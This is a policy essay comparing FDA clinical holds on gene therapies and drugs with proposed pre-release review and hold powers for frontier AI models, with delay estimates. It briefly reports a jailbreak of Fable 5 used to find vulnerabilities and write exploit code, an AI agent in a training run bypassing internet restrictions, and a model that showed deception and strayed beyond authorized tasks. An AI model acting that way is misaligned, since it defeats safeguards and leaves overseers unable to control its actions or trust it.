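In January 2026, the FDA stopped trials of two REGENXBIO gene therapies, RGX-111 for Hurler syndrome and RGX-121 for Hunter syndrome, because of a tumor in a child who had received only one of them. In these rare inherited diseases, the body can't break down certain large sugars, which build up and damage the brain. Doctors deliver each therapy as a single dose into the fluid around the brain.

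REGENXBIO (2026) announced that a routine brain scan had found the tumor in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. The child had no symptoms. After surgeons removed the tumor, an early genetic analysis found that DNA from the therapy had inserted into the child's DNA and that a nearby gene that can drive cancer was overactive. The company said it had not established the cause. None of the other nine patients who received RGX-111 or the 32 who received RGX-121 had a reported tumor.

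Curran Simpson, REGENXBIO's chief executive, was surprised that FDA had also stopped RGX-121. He pointed out that the two therapies were separate and that doctors had treated some RGX-121 patients almost seven years earlier. On 7 February, FDA (2026) declined to approve RGX-121. It noted in its letter that the two products had the same outer virus shell and a similar design of the DNA inside. Because the other product's DNA had turned up in the tumor's genome, FDA wrote, RGX-121 might carry a similar risk.

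FDA had the stronger argument. Thirty-two patients without a tumor are too few to rule out a serious risk. If RGX-121 caused a tumor in one patient in 20, the chance of seeing none among 32 would still be about one in five. That chance would be higher if tumors took years to appear, because some of the 32 would not yet have had time to develop one. Simpson's figures would have been much stronger evidence against a common side effect that appears within weeks.

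In the same letter, FDA refused approval mainly because REGENXBIO had not shown that RGX-121 worked. It listed the tumor among comments that did not block approval, although it had stopped the trial over the tumor ten days earlier. The two decisions are compatible. FDA can order a hold because it knows too little about a risk, and it did not need to resolve that risk in a letter refusing approval on other grounds. It did ask for an updated safety summary and the results of the company's own search for inserted DNA.

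REGENXBIO's March results still listed both holds. On 14 May, the company reported that FDA had lifted the hold on RGX-121, which had therefore lasted at least a month and at most about three and a half months. The company called it a partial hold in May but had called it only a "clinical hold" in January. FDA may have narrowed the hold in between, or it may have been partial from the start.

There was no such news about RGX-111, which had caused the alarm. It was reasonable for FDA to release RGX-121 first, because it was under suspicion only for resembling RGX-111, which had been linked to an actual tumor. Ten patients are also too few to give much idea of how often another tumor might occur with RGX-111.

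A single case can stop much larger trials too. In February 2025, Moderna disclosed that the FDA had put a Phase 3 trial of its norovirus vaccine on hold after one participant developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. About one or two people in 100,000 develop the syndrome each year, vaccinated or not, so investigators can estimate how likely one case is in a trial of a given size. They have no comparable figure for brain tumors in small children with Hurler syndrome.

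### The second hold on RGX-121

By early August, REGENXBIO had reported a positive July meeting with FDA, at which the agency confirmed that the company needed no further studies before reapplying for approval. The company planned to reapply by the end of September. The safety data it had already sent to FDA included patients' scans.

Eighteen days later, REGENXBIO announced another hold. Scans had found a small nodule or cyst on the spines of five patients who had received RGX-121 three to six years before. All five had no symptoms and were doing well. Radiologists thought the growths were probably benign, and there were none in the brain. The company put off its new application.

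Doctors found the growths because of the first pair of holds. After the tumor in the RGX-111 patient, REGENXBIO had expanded its monitoring to include scans of the spine as well as the brain, and the evidence it collected led to the second hold. Spine scans are not a normal part of care for Hunter syndrome, or of trials in it. Some of the growths may well have been there in May, when FDA released RGX-121 based on the evidence available at the time, but nobody had looked for them.

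These growths may be unrelated to the therapy. Roberto Giugliani, a geneticist who commented for the company, suggested that they could be part of Hunter syndrome itself. Scanning untreated patients could test this, but only about 2,000 people worldwide have a diagnosis, and many of the children would need sedation to lie still. Without that comparison, five growths among a few dozen patients could be a dangerous effect of the therapy or a harmless feature of the disease that nobody had noticed before.

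REGENXBIO needs more than a better protocol to resolve this. Simpson said that the findings called for longer follow-up and more analysis, and the investigators planned only to repeat the scans from time to time. Evidence that a growth has stayed the same size for a year would be reassuring, but it takes a year to collect. FDA's thirty days to answer would then be a small part of the hold, however quickly the company worked. As in January, the company announced the hold before receiving FDA's full letter, so at first it did not have the agency's complete list of questions.

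### Harm after release

The growths on the spine may be harmless, so RGX-121 shows only that FDA can change its mind about a trial it has released. Magrolimab, a cancer drug from Gilead, is a clearer warning. In January 2022, FDA placed a partial hold on trials that combined it with azacitidine, a standard chemotherapy drug, after investigators reported more unexpected serious reactions in one group of patients than in another. FDA lifted the hold for the main blood cancer trials in April, after reviewing safety data from each trial.

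Less than two years later, a Phase 3 trial in acute myeloid leukemia found a higher risk of death among patients who took magrolimab. Gilead stopped the trial in February 2024 and abandoned the drug for blood cancers, and FDA put the remaining studies in those diseases on full hold. FDA was not necessarily wrong to lift the first hold, because the higher risk emerged from a large randomized trial that could not have continued under a permanent hold. But patients who enrolled after April 2022 faced a risk that had not been found in the safety review.

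The FDA can put trials of a drug on hold even after approving it. In September 2025, Intercept withdrew its liver drug Ocaliva from the US market after more than eight years of sales, and the FDA put the drug's trials on hold.

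## The delay if AI releases were held at FDA rates

An AI rule comparable to the IND system would require a developer to notify a government body before releasing a new model and then wait a fixed number of days. The developer could then release the model unless the government extended the wait by ordering a hold. No U.S. federal law worked this way in December 2026, although several orders and bills contained parts of such a rule. FDA's figures for fiscal year 2013 give a rough estimate of the delay the full rule would cause.

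### Proposals for a wait before release

The comparison between AI and drug regulation is older than the current bills. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined it in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* (2024) called for serious consideration of "approval regulation" for frontier models, the most capable AI models, but said significant work had to come first. Under approval regulation, a company can't release a product until the regulator agrees, as when FDA decides whether a drug may go on sale. The IND system is lighter because a trial can begin if FDA stays silent.

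In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed that the administration was considering an order to require FDA-style review of frontier models before release, according to *The Framework Newsletter 05.12.2026* (Settra, 2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed a milder order, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates with the help of classified tests of their cybersecurity capabilities.

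FDA's initial review also lasts 30 days, but the order gives nobody the power to extend its 30-day period and does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. BGR Group (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted only 14 days.

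The administration settled the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If developers feel unable to release a model until officials are satisfied, the arrangement may work much like FDA's power to impose holds, but without the written reasons and deadlines that bind the agency.

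Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would make the wait compulsory by requiring developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that a developer would not need the NSA's approval or have to fix the problems the agency found. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA's tests take longer than 21 days. A developer that withheld access would get a warning and seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

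Other proposals would let the government stop a release. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would allow this for the most advanced models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had published no text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked Congress in June to give the government power to block or delay dangerous releases. It also wanted mandatory independent testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Quartz, 2026).

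Two more bills would make government evaluation a condition of release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, would require developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the requirement without mentioning a time limit. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a 2025 Senate bill would bar the release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer took part in an Energy Department program. The penalty would be $1 million a day. If a law required a completed review but set no deadline, a slow agency could delay a release indefinitely without objecting to the model.

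One proposal comes closer to the IND system's default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have to evaluate each model before release, but the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the rule would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up. Unlike FDA, CAISI could not order a hold if it ran out of time.

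| | Wait before release | What triggers it | Power to stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND system | 30 days | First application to test a drug in people | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, voluntary | NSA designation, based on cyber capabilities | No |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | At least 21 days | High performance on tasks that pose serious risks | No |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | None reported | Most advanced capabilities | Yes |

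Some bills would require no wait. The FRONTIER Act would require a transparency report "before or when" a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), so a company could publish both on the same day. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar provision, which largely matches recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

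The federal government has already stopped two AI models without any of these rules. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). On 26 June, the department let about 100 companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Mills reports, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

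The restrictions lasted 18 days. They resembled a hold on a running trial more than one on a new application, because people were already using the models. The exemption of 26 June was much like replacing a full hold with a partial one. The senators complained that the department and Anthropic had negotiated in private. They asked the administration for its criteria for lifting restrictions, its timelines for decisions, and its process for companies to submit evidence or appeal, most of which FDA's rules cover for clinical holds.

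### The average delay

Applying the 2013 figures to AI illustrates the possible delay but does not forecast it. The illustration assumes that developers submit 1,410 models under a rule that requires a thirty-day wait and lets the government hold releases, and that the government treats the models exactly as FDA treated the 1,410 drug applications.

| Outcome | Models | Days of waiting | Days on hold in the first year | Total days for the group |
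|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 1,285 | 30 | 0 | 38,550 |
| Hold lifted within a year | 64 | 30 | 111 | 9,024 |
| Hold not lifted within a year | 61 | 30 | 365 | 24,095 |
| All | 1,410 | | | 71,669 |

The total comes to about 51 days per model. Thirty of these are the wait, and the other 21 come from holds:

(64 × 111 + 61 × 365) / 1,410 ≈ 21

The delay of about 21 days includes the 61 longest holds, which account for three quarters of the time on hold. Counting only the 64 holds that ended in release would leave those out and reduce the delay to about 5 days.

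The 21-day figure is based on using 111 days, the median for released holds, as their average. The true average could have been from 76 to 221 days, so holds added between about 19 and 26 days per application. The range is fairly narrow because most of the total comes from the 61 applications that each count as 365 days.

The average depends more on how those 61 projects are counted. Applications that sponsors withdrew after a hold count here as on hold for the whole year. If 30 of the 61 sponsors had given up for reasons unrelated to FDA, and their holds counted as no delay, the average would fall from 21 days to 13. But the average excludes any delay after the first year. If all 61 projects had stayed on hold for a second year, counting that year would raise the average to about 37 days.

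Adding the thirty-day wait to the hold counts a few days twice, because FDA orders these holds before the wait ends. In Marlow's case the overlap was two days. Even if FDA had ordered every hold on the first day, correcting for the overlap would lower the average by less than three days per application.

On these figures, the wait would cause more delay overall than the holds, so the length of the executive order's review period, which was disputed, matters a good deal. The average delay would be about 42 days with the Secure AI Act's 21-day wait instead of the 30-day one, and about 111 days with the 90-day wait in the draft order. A developer could reduce the delay from any fixed wait by notifying the government while still finishing its own tests.

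About 91% of the models would go on sale after thirty days, while the other 9% would lose a further 235 days each, on average, within the first year. Hardly any developer would therefore experience the average delay of 51 days. Developers and their customers can plan for a thirty-day wait much more easily than for a one-in-eleven chance of losing most of a year. The five senators had a similar worry about the Commerce Department's action, that customers who couldn't predict their access to American models would turn to Chinese ones.

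### Other hold rates and lengths

An AI regulator might order holds much more or less often than CDER did in 2013, and its holds might be shorter or longer. The table below multiplies each of three hold rates by each of three average lengths. The lowest rate, 5.2%, is the lower of the two possible figures for new cancer drugs, and the highest is CBER's rate in fiscal year 2021. The shortest length, 18 days, is how long the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic lasted.

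| Hold rate | Average hold of 18 days | Average hold of 111 days | Average hold of 235 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 1 day | 6 days | 12 days |
| 8.9% | 2 days | 10 days | 21 days |
| 26% | 5 days | 29 days | 61 days |

Each entry is the delay that holds would add per model, on top of the wait. The middle entry, 10 days, is twice the 5 days for released holds alone because the table counts a 111-day delay for every model on hold, including those that would stay on hold for the full year at FDA rates.

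The average delay per release ranges from 1 to 61 days. If holds lasted 18 days, even a regulator that stopped one model in four would delay the average release by less than a week. If they lasted 235 days, stopping about 13% of models would cause as much delay on average as a thirty-day wait. CBER's hold rate exceeded 13% in fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

The rate and length of holds may be linked. A regulator that ordered a hold over every missing document would have a high rate, but many of its holds would be short because the developer would only have to send the document. A regulator that settled small problems by phone would order fewer holds, and those would tend to be the difficult ones. The corner entries of the table, where both numbers are high or both are low, may therefore be less likely than they look.

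### Several releases a year

An AI developer may release several models in a year, and each submission would carry its own risk of a hold. If the chance is 8.9% each time and the outcomes are independent, a developer that makes four submissions has a 31% chance of at least one hold:

1 − (1 − 0.089)⁴ ≈ 0.31

With eight submissions the chance is 52%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The same people usually build and test all of a company's models, so a fault in one may well turn up in the next. A developer could also learn from its first hold and avoid a second. If a developer's four models always passed or failed together, its chance of at least one hold would be only 8.9%, but a hold would stop all four. If no two of its models ever went on hold in the same year, the chance would be 35%. The average number of holds is the same in both cases, about one for every eleven submissions.

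The number of submissions would depend on how the rule defined a new model. A rule based on the IND system, where only the first application brings a thirty-day wait, might let a developer update a model freely after its first release. But under a rule that used the FRONTIER Act's trigger, which includes substantially modified models, every major update would start another wait and could be put on hold.

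A developer with four evenly spaced releases a year would release a model about every 91 days. The thirty-day wait would delay each model by a month but wouldn't reduce the number released, because the company could work on the next model in the meantime. A 111-day hold would last longer than the gap between releases, so the next model might be ready before the government lifted the hold on the previous one. The developer might then abandon the older model. A study like FDA's would count that model as not released within a year, even though the people who would have used it had lost little.

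### AI progress during a hold

A delay of a given length can set an AI developer back more or less depending on how fast the field is moving. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks and then has the model attempt them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

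In a January note, METR (2026) explained that a model's time horizon refers to the human labor it can replace, and that models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. A model with a ten-hour time horizon therefore can't necessarily work alone for ten hours.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizons of the most capable models doubled about every seven months, and the pace may have quickened in 2024. At the seven-month pace, time horizons would grow by a little over 40% in 111 days, the median length of the released holds in the 2013 study. Suppose a developer submits a model with a ten-hour time horizon, the longest of any at the time. After 111 days on hold, it would be released when the best models had a time horizon of a little over fourteen hours.

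At the same pace, time horizons would grow by about a tenth during a thirty-day wait. They would slightly more than double in 235 days, the average delay for an application on hold, and more than triple in a year. A developer whose model had been on hold for a year would probably have little reason to release it, unless it was much cheaper to run than newer models or could do something they couldn't.

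Faster progress would make a hold of the same length more burdensome. If time horizons doubled every three and a half months instead of every seven, they would double during a 111-day hold and grow more than tenfold in a year. A hold power that seemed tolerable when Congress granted it could become much more burdensome within a few years, even if the agency resolved holds just as quickly.

Estimates for individual models are also imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, or more than three doublings. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Still, testing one model before a 111-day hold and a rival model after it might not establish that the rival's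 time horizon was 40% longer.

A wait and a hold would also affect competition differently. If every developer had to wait thirty days, the public would get each model a month later, but no company covered by the rule would fall behind another. A hold would stop one company's model while its rivals kept releasing theirs, so a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its whole lead in a 111-day hold.

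## Why an AI hold could be shorter or longer than a drug hold

Much of the time on a drug hold goes into work that an AI developer would not have to do, such as testing animals or making a new batch of tablets. But AI developers face other obstacles, and a new regulator might be slower than the FDA to decide whether a fix is good enough. The table lists what may have to happen before a hold is lifted. The entries for AI are rough judgments, because the United States has never had a formal hold system for models.

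| What the hold waits for | Drug trial | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A missing document | Days, if the sponsor has it | Days, if the developer has it |
| A missing test | Often months, for an animal study | Often days, for a software test |
| A better safeguard | A new protocol | A new filter, or fewer users |
| The cause of a harm | A review of each patient | Repeated trials of the same prompt |
| A change to the product | A new formula and new batches | Retraining |
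| Agreement on what is good enough | Decades of FDA guidance | Few settled standards |
| The agency's answer | Usually within thirty days | Depends on the law |

### Faults that a developer can fix quickly

GH Research spent more than two years on hold with GH-001, partly because the FDA wanted new inhalation studies in animals. If a regulator asked an AI developer for a missing test, the developer could often run it as software, asking the model thousands of questions in one day and repeating them on a changed version the next. Some tests would still be slow. For example, researchers have to recruit untrained people and watch them work to find out whether a model helps them do dangerous laboratory tasks.

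AI developers have less of a speed advantage when a hold is due to missing documents. A drug company that already has the test results for a batch can send them just as fast, and both must then wait for the agency to read what they sent.

Harm is easier to investigate in software than in a drug trial. Rapt couldn't safely give zelnecirnon to more people to learn whether it had caused one patient's liver failure, but an AI developer can enter the same prompt again or try it on other models. Anthropic did both in June 2026, during the 18 days when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify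 the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the company did not have to retrain Fable 5 itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* credits this one classifier with ending the standoff.

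The filter made the product somewhat worse, since it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Drug sponsors make similar concessions, as Rocket did when it resumed its gene therapy trial at a lower dose. A developer hurrying to end a hold might accept a crude filter that annoys users for months afterwards, and the length of the hold would not reflect that inconvenience.

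A developer can also shorten a hold by releasing the model to fewer people. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Partial releases make it harder to say when a hold ends. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating over which of its partners could use Mythos 5.

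### What could keep a model on hold

A filter works best against requests it can recognize. If the problem is instead that a model deceives its users or goes beyond the tasks they have authorized, the developer may have to retrain it, which is more like reformulating a drug. A short round of training might take days or weeks. Repeating pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, could take months. The developer would also have to repeat its earlier tests, because new training can change behavior that was previously acceptable.

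Even a developer with a working fix may not know whether it is good enough. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
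- how little effort an attacker needs to use it; and
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's discovery should score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same things. But the June outline doesn't set a score at which a government should stop a model or let it return. Standards for broader risks are no more developed. In September, OpenAI was still saying it would advocate common international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop.

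When the department let some organizations use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government. The FDA must give a drug sponsor its objections in writing. An AI developer without written objections may fix the wrong thing, and each failed attempt brings another review.

Suppose each fix takes an AI developer ten days and each review takes the agency thirty. A hold with one round of each would last 40 days, but a hold with three rounds would last 120, longer than the 111-day median for released drug holds. The agency's reviews would take 90 of those 120 days, whereas sponsors probably account for most of the time in a typical drug hold, so faster reviews would help AI developers more. Cutting each review to fifteen days would shorten the 40-day hold by more than a third, but would shorten a 111-day drug hold with one response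 by at most 14%.

A clear procedure could prevent some of the failed attempts. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government be able to block dangerous models, but only through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland is probably right, but an agency can still give written reasons and meet a deadline when experts disagree about the risk.

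Staffing may also limit the agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyze and approve Fable 5, CyberScoop reported. A team that reviewed one model at a time and spent two weeks on each could review 26 a year. If five developers each released four models a year, first reviews alone would take 40 weeks. More staff would help, but an AI agency would struggle to match company salaries, as the FDA has. Anthropic has offered to lend government testers technical staff and computing power, which would speed up reviews but make the agency depend on a company it is supposed to judge.

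Without a legal deadline, a developer might finish its fix and get no reply, as drug sponsors could before 1997. The June restrictions ended fairly quickly without one, but they affected a leading company's newest models and had a cabinet secretary's attention. A smaller developer might wait longer. Anthropic's account doesn't say when the classifier was finished, so we can't tell how much of the 18 days went into the repair and how much into persuading the government.

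### Delays that AI companies chose in 2026

Companies have also stopped or delayed their own work over safety concerns, which gives some idea of how long repairs take.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | To strengthen security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent got around internet restrictions |
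| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI spent two weeks attacking and hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer because it wanted more evidence of alignment (that the model would behave as its developers intended), and gathering that evidence had no similar timetable.

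In September an AI agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company would resume training and evaluation once it had validated a fix and tested further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives 1 October as the end of the pause. The fault was in the barriers around the model, which engineers could repair and test directly. A pause for a fault in a model's own behavior may need to be longer than this one, which lasted 11 days.

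GPT-6.1 Astra had faults of that kind. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, at most two months after the planned release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may already have been working on the newer model, so it didn't necessarily fix the problem in that time. Because GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, a count like FDA's 2013 study would list it as a hold that never ended.

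Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. It was to run from November to January, and no incident had prompted it. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland writes, modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both views can be right, since one company can lose much of its lead in six weeks without the whole field slowing by much.

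These cases are only a rough guide to how long an AI hold would last. Each company chose the problem, the standard and the date for resuming. An official hold could take longer because the company would also have to convince an outside reviewer. On the other hand, a company with a finished model that it can't sell has more reason to hurry than one that postpones early training. Three of the four decisions concerned training, and a developer may be able to make up some of that lost time before release.

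Amodei announced that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. A release pause is closer to a hold than a training pause is. Some filters may take longer than 18 days to get ready. In June, Anthropic had to block one known technique, while a filter for a more capable model has to work against techniques that nobody has tried yet.

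### How preparation affects the hold rate

FDA has reviewed INDs since the 1960s, and sponsors can learn from its guidance, from meetings with the agency, and from consultants who have been through the process many times. This helps explain why FDA held only 8.9% of new applications in the 2013 study. Developers and reviewers would all be new to an AI hold system, so the hold rate might well start closer to the 26% seen in fiscal year 2021 at CBER, which has many inexperienced sponsors.

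Guidance for AI would also go out of date sooner. CDER's reviewers were still using a 1998 manual in fiscal year 2013. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If an agency took two years to write a testing guide, the guide might describe models that nobody was submitting any more.

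The rate of AI holds would be kept down partly because there are few leading developers and they can afford large safety teams. Anthropic had also worked with government testers for nearly two years by June 2026. Companies may also drop weak models before a regulator sees them. If a hold system had been in force in September, OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without submitting it, and the model would not have counted as an application or a hold.

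A low hold rate may require long preparation. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the preclinical safety studies for an IND take 12 to 18 months. That is roughly 17 to 26 times the delay from holds in the 2013 study, which averaged about 21 days per application in the first year. Figures on holds therefore understate the total delay that review causes, although sponsors would do many of the safety studies anyway.

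FDA thinks some of the preparation is unnecessary. OncoDaily's *FDA Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Accelerate and Modernize Clinical Development* (2026) reports that the agency found some companies had submitted more manufacturing data than a first trial in humans needs, and that it estimated clearer expectations could save companies six to 12 months. Even six months is more than eight times the average delay from holds.

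The combined effect can be large. *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) compares Phase 1 timelines of up to two years in the United States with about nine months in China. Holds can't explain most of that gap, because most applications never go on hold.

AI developers have so far prepared for release much faster. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. But if a new law set vague standards, developers might run every test an official could conceivably ask for. The agency could then report very few holds even though models came out months later than they otherwise would have. To detect this delay, the agency would need to record when developers finished training each model as well as when they submitted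 it.

### The argument over cost

People who consider such holds acceptable can argue that most models would lose only the fixed wait, and that a few weeks matter little compared with an irreversible disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and that progress will still seem fast. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is twice the 21 days that holds would add to the average release at the FDA's 2013 rates.

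Supporters also argue that even if officials might judge badly, the alternative is to let the developer decide alone, with its own revenue at stake. Lifland sees many huge problems with giving the government the power to block releases but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Even after its experience in June, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

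The June restrictions are also the best evidence for the other side. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models* that the order came with little documentation, and Anthropic called it disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. If the company's tests were right, an attacker could have switched to a weaker model, while honest customers lost the best one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can check its claim about other models.

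Opponents also worry about competition and lost benefits. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a 111-day hold on the leading model could use up about 30% to 60% of that lead. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days before Amodei's September essay, and Parekh sides with Huang. Medical advances can also come too late, as they did for Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as Amodei expects, people could die because of a long hold on a model that would have done no harm.

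Other critics think delays of this length would achieve too little. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Developers would lose little because they could continue their research with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

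A hold on public release would slow research even less if the developer could keep using the model internally. Such a hold could prevent misuse by criminals but not an accident inside the company. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use too. Blocking them would address more of the danger but also interrupt the developer's research.

Much of the disagreement over release holds is about how often they would prevent serious harm. Suppose a hold costs the developer and its customers $100 million, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $50 billion. Such holds are worth their cost if more than one in 500 prevents a disaster. Supporters believe the share is well above such a threshold, and opponents believe it is below. Neither side can measure the share directly, because nobody sees what a model on hold would have done after release.

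Other points in dispute are easier to settle. Testers can give the same dangerous task to the new model and to those already available, as Anthropic did in June. If the existing models do equally well, a hold prevents little harm, particularly if some of them are foreign models that an American agency can't withdraw. Anthropic's comparison included one such model, the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Tests can also show how quickly competitors catch up during a hold. The two sides also disagree about how promptly an agency would respond once a developer had fixed the fault. The agency could help settle this by publishing the dates of each order, fix and decision.
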